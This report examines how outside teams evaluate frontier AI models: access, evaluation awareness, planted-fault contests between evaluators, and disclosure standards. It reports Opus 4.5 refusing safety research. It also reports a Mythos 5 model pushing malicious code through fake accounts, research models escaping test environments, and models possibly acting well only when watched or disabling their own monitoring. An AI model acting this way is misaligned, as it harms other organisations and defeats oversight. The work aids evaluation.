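Some outside reviews involve no testing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions and Anthropic redacted nothing. Reviewers working this way can catch bad reasoning but will seldom discover a fact that the company left out.

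Companies tend to summarize outside evaluations in a single word. The system card for Fable 5.1 describes METR's findings on AI research ability as "consistent" with Anthropic's assessment, and the Opus 5.5 card uses the same word for external testing. Consistency is easy to achieve, since an evaluator whose tests have little sensitivity will rarely contradict the company. It counts for more if the outside test had a good chance of producing a different answer.

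Anthropic and UK AISI studied the same nine runs from the Mythos 5 incident, so their agreement about those runs doesn't double the evidence on how often the model misbehaves. UK AISI's simulated repeats of the test do add evidence, because they produced new attacks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to the article, they differed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, so agreement on what a model did doesn't settle what it will do outside a test.

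### Claude Opus 4.5: two reassuring assessments

UK AISI and Anthropic both assessed Claude Opus 4.5 before its release in November 2025, and neither found a reason for serious alarm. Souly and colleagues at UK AISI asked the narrow question of whether the model would sabotage safety research if it worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. They tested a pre-release snapshot and could read its full chain of thought. Anthropic's assessment, in the model's system card, covered many more kinds of misconduct and included methods for examining the model's internals. Anthropic called Opus 4.5 its most robustly aligned model so far.

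The British team built its test on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model, here Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, plays the users and computer systems that another model deals with. The team thought Petri's standard scenarios often looked fake, so it intercepted the requests that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sends and used them to build an imitation of it. Skill made up for a lack of access here, since the team worked out from outside what an Anthropic employee could have looked up.

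The imitation was convincing on ordinary tasks. When models compared its transcripts with real ones from the institute's own staff, the best model identified the test only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise because they involved unusually sensitive work.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by Opus 4.5 or the three other models they tested. An AI judge flagged a few transcripts, but people reviewed some of these and found only false alarms. Nobody knows how many real cases the judge would have missed, because the team had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on. The team also acknowledges that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught.

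Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that the model is a careless saboteur and a 10% chance that it is a careful one, and the test would catch 90% of careless saboteurs but only 10% of careful ones. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a careless saboteur falls to about 1%, but the chance of a careful one is still 10%. The test's average sensitivity of 50% hides the fact that a null result is almost no evidence against the more dangerous kind of saboteur.

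The study also found that Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, especially if the research would reduce models' autonomy or involved the model in its own training. This positive finding doesn't depend on the test's sensitivity. The team saw the same behavior outside the test, when the model declined to help a researcher with a real project on evaluation awareness. A company that wants to use its models for safety research has reason to take this seriously, however well the model did on sabotage.

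Access also affected one of the comparisons between models. Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The rate for GPT-5 was zero, but the team couldn't read its chain of thought, and it wrote little else while using tools. The team could easily have missed signs of suspicion, so the zero shouldn't count as evidence that GPT-5 was less suspicious.

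The two assessments of Opus 4.5 don't conflict, but the British one confirms only a small part of Anthropic's. It supports the claim that the model doesn't openly sabotage safety research, but it doesn't check for the other kinds of misconduct Anthropic looked for. The difference in snapshots seems less important. Souly and colleagues had to use the released version for one of their comparisons, and found that the two versions gave very similar results on other measures of evaluation awareness.

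### Claude Mythos 5.2: 43% or 96%?

The figures for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 look much harder to reconcile. Anthropic reported 43% in November 2026, while UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

They did not measure the same thing. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. A transcript in which the model recognised the test but did nothing differently would score at most 5, so it would not count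 towards the 43%.

UK AISI counted cases in which the model considered the possibility, which is a much easier condition to meet. It also used different scenarios, so a reader can't subtract one figure from the other and conclude that awareness made no difference to the model's choices in about half the transcripts. Both figures can be correct, because they measure different things.

Comparisons over time have the same problem, even within one company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's figure of about 29% for transcripts in which Mythos Preview privately considered that it was being tested. That figure is not directly comparable with the 43% for Mythos 5.2, which counts only suspicions that changed a choice. Anthropic introduced new measurements of awareness with Mythos 5, which came between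 the two models. Its figures of 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5 are a better comparison for the 43% because they use the same scoring.

Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little indication of how much, or in what direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers most need this figure. Even 96% awareness does little damage to the results if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, but 43% is enough to make a clean audit unconvincing if suspicion makes the model behave much better. Evaluators with access to the model's activations could measure the difference by steering them.

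Evaluators who rely on written reasoning may soon have more trouble detecting awareness. According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The most any earlier model managed was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. A low rate of written suspicion will therefore be weaker evidence that a future model is unaware than it was for Opus 4.5.

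### Findings that outsiders can't check

People outside the company sometimes cannot reproduce a result. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. Most of the evidence, which includes tests of unreleased models and experiments on containing them, stays inside the companies. As an example, Holz cites disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this but notes that outsiders could not have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

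Readers can still give such reports some weight by considering the company's incentives. A company has little to gain from inventing a break-in by its own model, so its admission is credible even if nobody has reproduced it. It has much more to gain from saying there were no other incidents. That statement is also a null result, and outsiders can't measure how likely the search behind it was to find other incidents. Anthropic's count of three incidents in July was wrong, although it was honest as far as anyone knows.

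The Mythos 5 incident is a partial exception to Holz's argument. UK AISI discovered the incident because it ran the model on its own systems, without cyber safeguards, and could examine the transcripts. A government with that kind of access can find serious misbehaviour without waiting for the company to report it, but only in its own tests. The incidents Holz describes happened in the companies' tests.

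## How could evaluators be compared fairly in a test?

An organiser could measure the effects of access and skill separately by giving several teams the same models to evaluate and controlling what each team can see. Laboratories that test blood or drinking water already compare themselves in a similar way.

### How laboratories compare their results

Laboratories distinguish between repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory measures the same thing several times within a short period, with the same method, staff and equipment. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories use the same method. The international standard for both is ISO 5725, whose first part is ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023). In the basic model that ISO uses, each result has three parts:

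y = m + B + e

Here m is the general average, B is how far one laboratory's results tend to be above or below it, and e is the random error of a single measurement. For a team that evaluates AI, B would include the effects of its skill, scaffold, token budget and access, and e would be the random variation in a single run.

Suppose three teams each run the same test four times on the same model. Each team's runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the teams average 50, 56 and 62. The variance of the three averages is 36. Some of that is chance, because an average of four runs has an error variance of 2²/4 = 1. The between-team variance is therefore 36 − 1 = 35, a standard deviation of about 6 points.

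The organiser then repeats the test under matched conditions, and the averages become 54, 56 and 58. Their variance is 4, so the between-team variance falls from 35 to 3 (4 − 4/4). Most of the original spread therefore came from the teams' conditions. Single runs by two different teams could easily differ by 17 points before the matching (1.96 × √2 × √(35 + 4)), but a gap of more than about 7 points would be unusual afterwards.

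But if the organiser also made every team use the same scaffold, the matching removed some differences in skill as well as in conditions. To find out how much, the organiser could add a round in which access, time and tokens are equal but each team brings its own scaffold. If the averages in that round were 52, 56 and 60, the between-team variance would be 15. Access, time and tokens would then explain 20 of the original 35, the scaffolds 12, and other differences between the teams 3.

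The three teams' averages moved by much more than the random error, so the test can tell us about those teams. But three is far too few to learn about evaluators in general. Even with the tidy figures above, the standard deviation across all teams that might have taken part could be anywhere from 3 to 38 points.

Real evaluations can also be much noisier than this example. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that an AI judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it regraded them, even at temperature zero. In another benchmark by the same group, the measured difference between two set-ups had a median spread of 14.4 points across identical reruns, and 32.7 points in the worst case. The group doesn't call an effect an improvement if it is smaller than the spread between repeats. A contest between evaluators needs the same rule, so each team has to run its tests more than once.

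Laboratories use proficiency testing to find out how well each of them performs. IUPAC's *proficiency testing*, a dictionary entry from the international chemists' union, defines it as judging a participant in a comparison between laboratories against criteria set in advance. The organiser sends out test items, and the participants measure them without supervision. One common score is

z = (x − X) / σ

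where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. If the accepted value is 56 and σ is 3, a team that reports 62 has a z score of 2, which many schemes treat as the limit of a satisfactory result.

ISO 5725 covers reproducibility studies but excludes proficiency testing, because the two have different aims. In a reproducibility study, all laboratories use the same method to find out how precise it is, while in a proficiency test they work as they normally do. A fair comparison of AI evaluators needs a similar pair of rounds, one under matched conditions and one under the evaluators' usual conditions.

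Organisers also have a standard, ISO/IEC 17043 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which sets requirements for their competence and impartiality. ILAC's *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023), from the international association of accreditation bodies, gave organisers until 31 May 2026 to switch from the 2010 edition. The standard can serve as a basis for more specific rules in a particular field, so somebody could adapt it for AI. An AI company would be a poor organiser under any version of the standard if its own team were competing.

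### Preparing the models

The organiser begins with one frozen snapshot of the model, a copy that nobody will update or withdraw. A test that lasts several months needs this because companies change and retire models quickly. Of the 15 models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), ten were no longer available on 17 August 2026.

From this snapshot, the organiser makes 36 variants, 12 for each of three rounds. In each round, eight variants have one planted fault and four have none. The faults should include several kinds, such as a backdoor, a hidden ability or a bias towards one country. Some should show in the model's outputs and others should be easier to find with deeper access. The organiser has to choose this mix in advance, because a contest full of backdoors would make deep access look more valuable than a contest full of obvious biases would.

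The variants without a planted fault should get some harmless extra training. Otherwise a team could pick out the faulty ones by noticing which models had extra training. All the variants will also share any natural faults in the snapshot. If a team reports one of those, the organiser should record it separately and not count it as a false alarm.

The teams should not know how many variants are faulty, and the people who score the reports should not know which team wrote them. For each variant, a team gives the probability of a planted fault and describes the fault it suspects. The descriptions show how many faults the team actually found. The probabilities are scored by how well they rank faulty variants above sound ones, so a cautious team and an alarmist one get the same score if they rank the variants in the same order. For example, eight faulty variants and four sound ones make 32 pairs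 of one faulty and one sound variant. A team that gave the faulty variant the higher probability in 26 of those pairs scores 81%, while a team that guesses would average 50%.

### Three rounds

In the matched round, every team gets the lowest level of access that any of them normally has, which will often be API access. They also get the same token budget, number of days, staff hours and information about the model. In the usual round, each team works under its normal conditions. In the swapped round, the teams that usually have deep access get only the API, and the others get deep access.

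Teams will improve with practice, so each round needs new variants. The organiser should also reveal no answers until the end. An AI investigator could try all 36 variants beforehand to help divide them into three sets of similar difficulty. Teams will still learn somewhat from earlier rounds, and the design can measure this because one team in each later round repeats conditions it has already had.

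The following figures extend the invented example of a company's team and an outside team from earlier. They show the share of planted faults that each team finds if practice adds 8 percentage points per round:

| Round | Company team | Outside team | What the round helps to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | API: 50% | API: 30% | The teams' skill with an API |
| Usual | Deep access: 88% | API: 38% | What each team achieves in practice |
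| Swapped | API: 66% | Deep access: 86% | How much access helps each team |

The outside team had the same conditions in the matched and usual rounds, so its rise from 30% to 38% comes from practice. Subtracting those 8 points from the company team's 88% leaves 80%. In the swapped round, the company team went back to the API and found 66% rather than its earlier 50%, so two rounds of practice added 16 points. Subtracting those from the outside team's 86% leaves 70%. The organiser can now split the gap using 50% and 80% for the company team and 30% and 70% for the outside team.

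This correction assumes that both teams learn at the same rate. It would fail if deep access had taught the company team which outputs to look for, since the team would still know this when it returned to the API. With more teams, the organiser could have half start with deep access and half with the API. If practice adds the same amount to every team's second result, it raises the API results of the first half and the deep-access results of the other, so the two errors cancel.

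The usual round changes several conditions at once. If the company's team also gets more time and tokens, the 30 points it gains are the combined effect of all these conditions. To measure the effect of model access alone, the organiser would have to keep time, tokens and information the same as in the matched round.

Security restricts only some of these steps. Giving a company's team less access than usual carries no risk. Giving an outside team deep access to a closed model is the difficult step, but the team could work on the company's premises and equipment, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. If the company refuses, the contest still produces three of the four numbers.

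Using an open-weight model would avoid the security problem but create two others. The company's team would lose the advantage of knowing how its own model was made, and every team could compare the variants with the public original, which would make a planted change easier to find. The organiser could reduce the second problem by training the open model further in private and making all the variants from that version.

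### What the official guidance adds

The most relevant international guidance is the NAAIMES document on automated evaluation, completed in July 2026. Its rule is that scoring should always be standard, but prompts should be standard only where the purpose requires it. By that rule, a contest between evaluators should not have standard prompts, because getting a model to perform is part of what the teams are competing at. The organiser should set the same scoring and budget for all teams and let them choose their own prompts and scaffolds.

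To keep tuning separate from scoring, NAAIMES suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 100 questions, the final test would have 20 to 30, and a score near 50% would have a random error of 9 to 11 percentage points. According to NAAIMES, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the first two sets matters more. In a contest, the organiser should withhold the final questions from the teams so that none can tune on them, even by accident.

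Another recommendation is preregistration, which means writing down and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before receiving the model. For the contest, each team would register how strong its evidence must be before it raises an alarm, and the organiser would register how it will score the reports, so that neither could adjust the rules to suit the results.

Providers can also serve the same model with different capabilities, for example if one compresses it or limits how much text it can read. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check a few results against the developer's published scores. Planted-fault variants have no published scores, so the organiser would need to run the same short set of questions through every team's connection and look for differences.

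The organiser should send evaluators the actual questions, since a recipe for producing them may yield different ones. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the published results of three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of tests. On one benchmark, the official run and the new run used the same recipe but selected different examples, so the two runs weren't comparable. On another, about 92% of the individual scores matched, and the rest probably differed because the models answer partly at random.

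NAAIMES's guidance covers only part of what the contest needs, because it deals with existing capability tests that are graded automatically. It leaves out agents, propensities, safeguards and the interpretation of results, and it doesn't cover searching a model for a hidden fault.

NAAIMES draws on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. It takes three principles for designing a test from the draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. NAAIMES's bibliography still lists it as an initial public draft.

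Princeton University's comment on that draft, *NIST benchmark reliability*, argues that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and that NIST should make reliability a separate objective. Evaluators also need to be reliable as well as accurate, because a team that finds half the faults on average is less useful if nobody can predict which ones it will find.

### Analysing the results

NIST's guidance on statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

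A team in the contest can therefore be clearly better at finding the eight faults in one round without being clearly better at finding faults in general. Showing that it is better in general would require more faults, because repeating the search on the same eight variants would only make the result for those eight more certain.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a method that other sciences use widely. They tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. An organiser could apply it to teams in place of models and to faults in place of questions. If p is the chance that a team finds a fault, the equation would be

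log(p / (1 − p)) = s + a + i − d

where s is the team's skill, a is the average effect of its access, i is how much more or less than average this team benefits from that access, and d is how hard the fault is to find. The model is "mixed" because it treats some terms as fixed and others, here the faults' difficulties, as random draws from a larger population. It can then allow for one round having harder faults than another, provided that some teams or conditions connect the rounds. The cost is a longer list of assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

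The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. They tended to get a given table problem either right every time or wrong every time, but their answers to the logic problems changed more from one attempt to the next.

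Teams could differ in the same way. Suppose two teams each find half the faults. If the first team always finds the same half, repeating its search adds nothing. If the second team has a 50% chance of finding each fault in each search, two independent searches would find 75% of the faults on average. The first team probably lacks a method or some access, while the second might do better just by having another colleague repeat the work.

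### Objections to the design

Planted faults may be unlike real ones. Experiments with planted behaviours suggest that the way researchers train a fault into a model affects which tools can find it. An organiser could plant each kind of fault in several ways and check whether the ranking of the teams changes. It could also include old snapshots of a model with a real fault that the company found, later fixed and kept private. There would be few of these, and they would be skewed towards the kinds of fault that company staff already know how to find. Still, a team that did well on planted faults and badly on these would learn that its methods may work less well on real faults.

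The small number of models is a harder problem. With eight faults in a round, the score of a team that finds half of them has a random error of about 18 percentage points. The organiser would need about 95 faults per team to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a team that finds 40% of faults and one that finds 60%. Fewer would be enough if both teams searched the same variants, because hard faults would then lower both scores. Medical laboratories often go through several rounds of proficiency testing a year. AI evaluators could also build up results over several rounds, but with three matched rounds a year and eight faults in each, reaching 95 would take four years, and by then the staff and tools would have changed. AI investigators like the one in AuditBench could reach that number quickly, but they can't stand in for human teams.

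Company teams may not want to join, because they have more to lose than to gain from a public ranking. They do accept a similar idea in principle, since the Frontier Model Forum lists replication testing as one way an outsider can confirm a company's work. An organiser could reduce the risk by publishing results under code names, but should still announce the participants beforehand so that no company can leave unnoticed after a bad round. If no company joined, the organiser could still compare outside teams with different usual access, but wouldn't learn how much better the companies' own evaluators are.

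Equal conditions can also hide the value of deep access. A team that specialises in reading activations would look mediocre in a round where everyone has only an API. Its score would be a fair measure of its API work, but would mislead a company deciding whom to give deeper access. The usual and swapped rounds are meant to correct this, so the organiser shouldn't publish a ranking from the matched round alone.

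Cost may be the decisive objection to such a test. The team in the 2025 sandbagging exercise spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours on each. At that rate, two teams testing 36 variants each would need about 3,500 person-hours, roughly a year's work for two people, not including the cost of computing or of making the variants. NAAIMES leaves open whether evaluations that use less computing count as good practice.

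The organiser could start with a smaller test. UK AISI summarises the French institute's advice to evaluators with limited resources, which is to decide first which decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step, and then to begin with light tests. If the decision is whether to give one outside team deeper access, the organiser needs to know only what that team finds with and without it. Half the team could work with deep access and half with the API, on the same 12 variants. This test would leave out the company's team and take about 1,150 person-hours.

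### Exercises in 2026

In 2026, NIST started the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which already has some of the infrastructure needed to compare evaluators fairly. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that AITE tests models on held-out datasets in a sealed-off environment, starting with image analysis. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, participation is voluntary and the programme will expand in four phases, with later phases adding models, datasets and evaluation methods. NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few tasks.

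AITE compares models under a single evaluator. To compare evaluators, NIST would have to reverse the arrangement by keeping the models' faults secret and letting several teams bring their own tests. The government institutes' joint tests came closer to this, but the teams shared methods and the models had no planted faults.

NIST is also working on guidance for studies of how much AI helps people with a task. These studies have a similar structure to the contest, with access to the model as the treatment and people's performance as the result. NIST published a draft of the guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the agency now uses.)

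## What should an evaluation report disclose about access?

Readers can compare evaluators only if reports state the conditions behind each result. Most published evaluations leave out even basic settings, and companies rarely publish the terms on which they grant access.

### How much reports disclose now

The largest count covers academic papers. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor searched an index of scholarly publications for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. An AI model sorted the 112,303 results and kept 18,574 papers that test a named language model on a practical task, such as answering medical questions or writing code. They obtained the full text of 4,766 papers and had the AI model extract the settings that each one reports:

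| Detail | Share of papers that give it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, for models that have the option | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies | 1.2% |

Reporting is improving slowly. The share of papers that give every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

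Papers usually name the model, but some leave out the version. In 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model tested was classified as GPT-3.5 or older. Only 207 named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and most of the rest said only "ChatGPT". Papers in leading journals report the version more often. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers from such journals, in which 96.9% gave the model version, though only 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

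The missing test dates, in four papers out of five, also make it hard to say exactly how far the literature trails the frontier, though it clearly does. On Epoch AI's index of ability, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 10.45 figure assumes that undated tests took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median lag to 14.84 points, and assuming a year's delay cuts it to 3.83. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median lag was 3.52 points.

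Companies' own results have similar gaps. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results from developers, leaderboards and independent evaluators. Of the records, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature or the maximum number of tokens. No record of an agent test included the limits on an attempt. In 180 cases, both the developer and a third party had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The third parties reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

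The database may have missed settings that a company gave only in a footnote, so the true figure for developers is probably above zero. But other evidence also suggests that these settings often go unreported. Most of the published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token budget, and *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay on how companies report benchmarks, criticizes OpenAI for publishing many results without the number of trials or an account of how it ran the test. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for government institutes, but CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 was specific, giving both the token cap and the weight of each kind of token.

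These omissions matter most when results conflict, because a reader who doesn't know the settings can't tell why. Reuel and colleagues found 181 measurements that more than one organisation had reported, and the scores differed by more than 5% in about half of them.

### What the proposed standards ask for

Several organisations have proposed rules for what a report should contain. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is among the most specific about the test itself. OpenAI wants reports on AI agents to state:

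- the claim, which may be about the most a model can do, the strength of its safeguards, or how it compares with other models
- the tasks, in enough detail to show what skills they test
- the system, including the model, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards
- the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money
- the elicitation methods
- the checks for cheating, refusals, sandbagging, evaluation awareness and leaked questions

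OpenAI also wants evaluators to give the expected cost of a success where they can. If one attempt costs $10 and works 2% of the time, a success costs $500 on average. Most criminals could afford enough attempts to succeed, so the 2% success rate alone might falsely reassure a reader.

The playbook does not require evaluators to state what the company refused them, who paid for the evaluation, or who could block publication. A report could therefore meet all its requirements without revealing that the company had vetoed half of the planned tests. The playbook also leaves out tests of propensity, on which OpenAI says more work is needed.

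Other proposals about test settings have the same gap. Gringras and Salahshoor's draft checklist, VERSIO-AI, has 13 items, including the snapshot, test date, reasoning mode and scaffold. STREAM is a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests in companies' model reports, starting with chemical and biological tests. Evaluation Cards puts results from many sources into a common format with 28 fields for each benchmark. One field records whether the developer or a third party ran the test, but not the terms between them.

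A second set of proposals deals with that relationship. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, planned to release its AEF-1 standard at its public launch, according to Transluce's event notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. It fills the gap in OpenAI's playbook, which a company can satisfy while controlling the evaluator.

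*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. These describe how much confidence an audit deserves, unlike the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can see. At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more private information and look at the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

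Under this proposal, an auditor would state the scope, assurance level, reasoning and conclusions, and would have to disclose financial ties to the company. The auditor would also list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true. The lapse rule is useful because a company may change a model within days of an audit.

The European Union's code of practice has more force than these proposals because it is tied to a law. A company that signs it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models before release. The report must justify the choice of outside evaluators and include their reports where confidentiality allows, or explain why there were no outside evaluators. NAAIMES notes that the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid, both within the test and for the real world. But the report is mainly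 for the regulator, and the public gets a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code also left open which evaluators qualify. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, the AI Office was still asking experts what independence and qualifications to require.

Adoption is hard to measure because a company can follow part of a voluntary standard without announcing it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the European code in 2025, and Meta refused. Thirty organisations have contributed results to the Evaluation Cards database, but contributing a score doesn't commit them to filling in the other fields. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says it has applied its playbook's principles in tests with the American and British government institutes. The assurance levels are still a proposal.

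### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published reviews that disclose much of what the proposals about test settings leave out. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning.

The review lists the private material METR saw: five passages Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. The review also gives METR's opinion that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, though METR thought Anthropic could have released part of one.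 METR said the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions.

METR also says where private information changed its mind, which is more useful than a list of documents. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

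The review also explains that Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and that METR reworded one point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. A veto would therefore have been visible, unlike a company's silent exit from METR's pilot with four companies.

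METR sent the first draft of its review to Anthropic on 25 February, and Anthropic revised its report. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from the review. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions of the report, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic answered. If METR had published only the second review, the original report would have looked better than it was.

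METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is an even better argument for disclosure. It concerns the risk that Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first answered differently, and Anthropic had followed up with each of them.

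METR's access to the survey questions and the follow-ups revealed several problems:

- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", which doesn't distinguish a negligible chance from 49%.
- The survey's title and wording may have encouraged low answers.
- One of the five employees never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR reported this in its original review and dropped it from the updated one because it expected Anthropic to correct the mistake.

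METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of such automation. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A company could truthfully summarise the review as "METR agrees", and a reader would wrongly assume that METR had found the company's evidence sufficient.

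Even these reviews leave gaps. METR gives the dates of its work but describes its staff only as "a small team". It lists the information Anthropic supplied but does not separately list any requests that Anthropic turned down.

### A one-page access statement

The best parts of these standards and reviews fit on one page. In the invented example below, an outside team tested whether a model called Larch would try to switch off its own monitoring while working as a coding agent.

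| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Larch 3, version of 27 February. The company trained it for two more weeks before release, and the team did not test the released version. |
| Safeguards | Filters off. Refusal training in place. |
| Access offered | API, raw chain of thought, fine-tuning. |
| Access used | API and raw chain of thought. The team had no time to fine-tune. |
| Information received | Before testing: a list of the tools that customers' agents will have. After the team had recorded its conclusions: the company's own results for the same behaviour. No conclusion depends on private evidence. |
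| Dates and staff time | 20 working days from 2 March. Three people, 480 hours. |
| Token budget and scaffold | 300 runs of up to two million tokens each. The company's standard scaffold, unchanged. A cap of 50 million tokens a day spread the runs over 12 days. |
| Requests refused | Steering to reduce evaluation awareness. The company cited security. |
| Choice of evaluator | The company approached two teams and chose this one. |
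| Payment | Fixed fee of $90,000, due whatever the result. Free tokens worth about $3,000. No team member owns shares in the company. |
| Review and redaction | The company saw the draft for five days. It could redact trade secrets and security details but could not block publication. It made one redaction, which does not affect the conclusions. |
| What the null result excludes | The team found no attempts in 300 runs across 30 scenarios. This excludes an average rate above about 1.1% in those scenarios, with 95% confidence. It does not exclude attempts that the model makes only when it is sure that nobody is testing it. |
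| When the result lapses | When the company changes the model, its tools or its monitoring. |

The figure of 1.1% comes from the number of runs and the sensitivity of the search. Suppose the team tried its method on 20 known attempts to switch off monitoring and detected 18, or 90%. If the model makes such an attempt in a share r of runs, the chance of finding none in 300 is

(1 − 0.9r)^300

The chance of finding nothing falls to 5% when the model makes an attempt in about 1.1% of runs. The test could easily miss lower rates. If the model made an attempt once in 1,000 runs, the team would have a 76% chance of finding nothing, yet the model would make about 100 attempts in every 100,000 runs of similar work for customers.

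Listing the access offered separately from the access used prevents a common misreading. If the team had mentioned only the access it was offered, a reader might assume that it had fine-tuned Larch and still found nothing. The statement also shows that time was the obstacle, so a company that wanted a better test should have offered more time.

The entry on refused requests shows which method the evaluator thought worth trying but could not use. Here the team wanted to reduce Larch's awareness of being tested. Because the company refused, the null result does little to rule out that Larch behaves well only when observed. Readers should be able to see whether the company refused a minor convenience or the one method that could have settled the question, though a refusal doesn't prove that it was hiding something.

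A report should also disclose whether the evaluators saw the company's results before reaching their own conclusions, because a team that sees them first may stop looking once its own results match. In the invented case, the team recorded its conclusions first, so its agreement with the company is stronger evidence.

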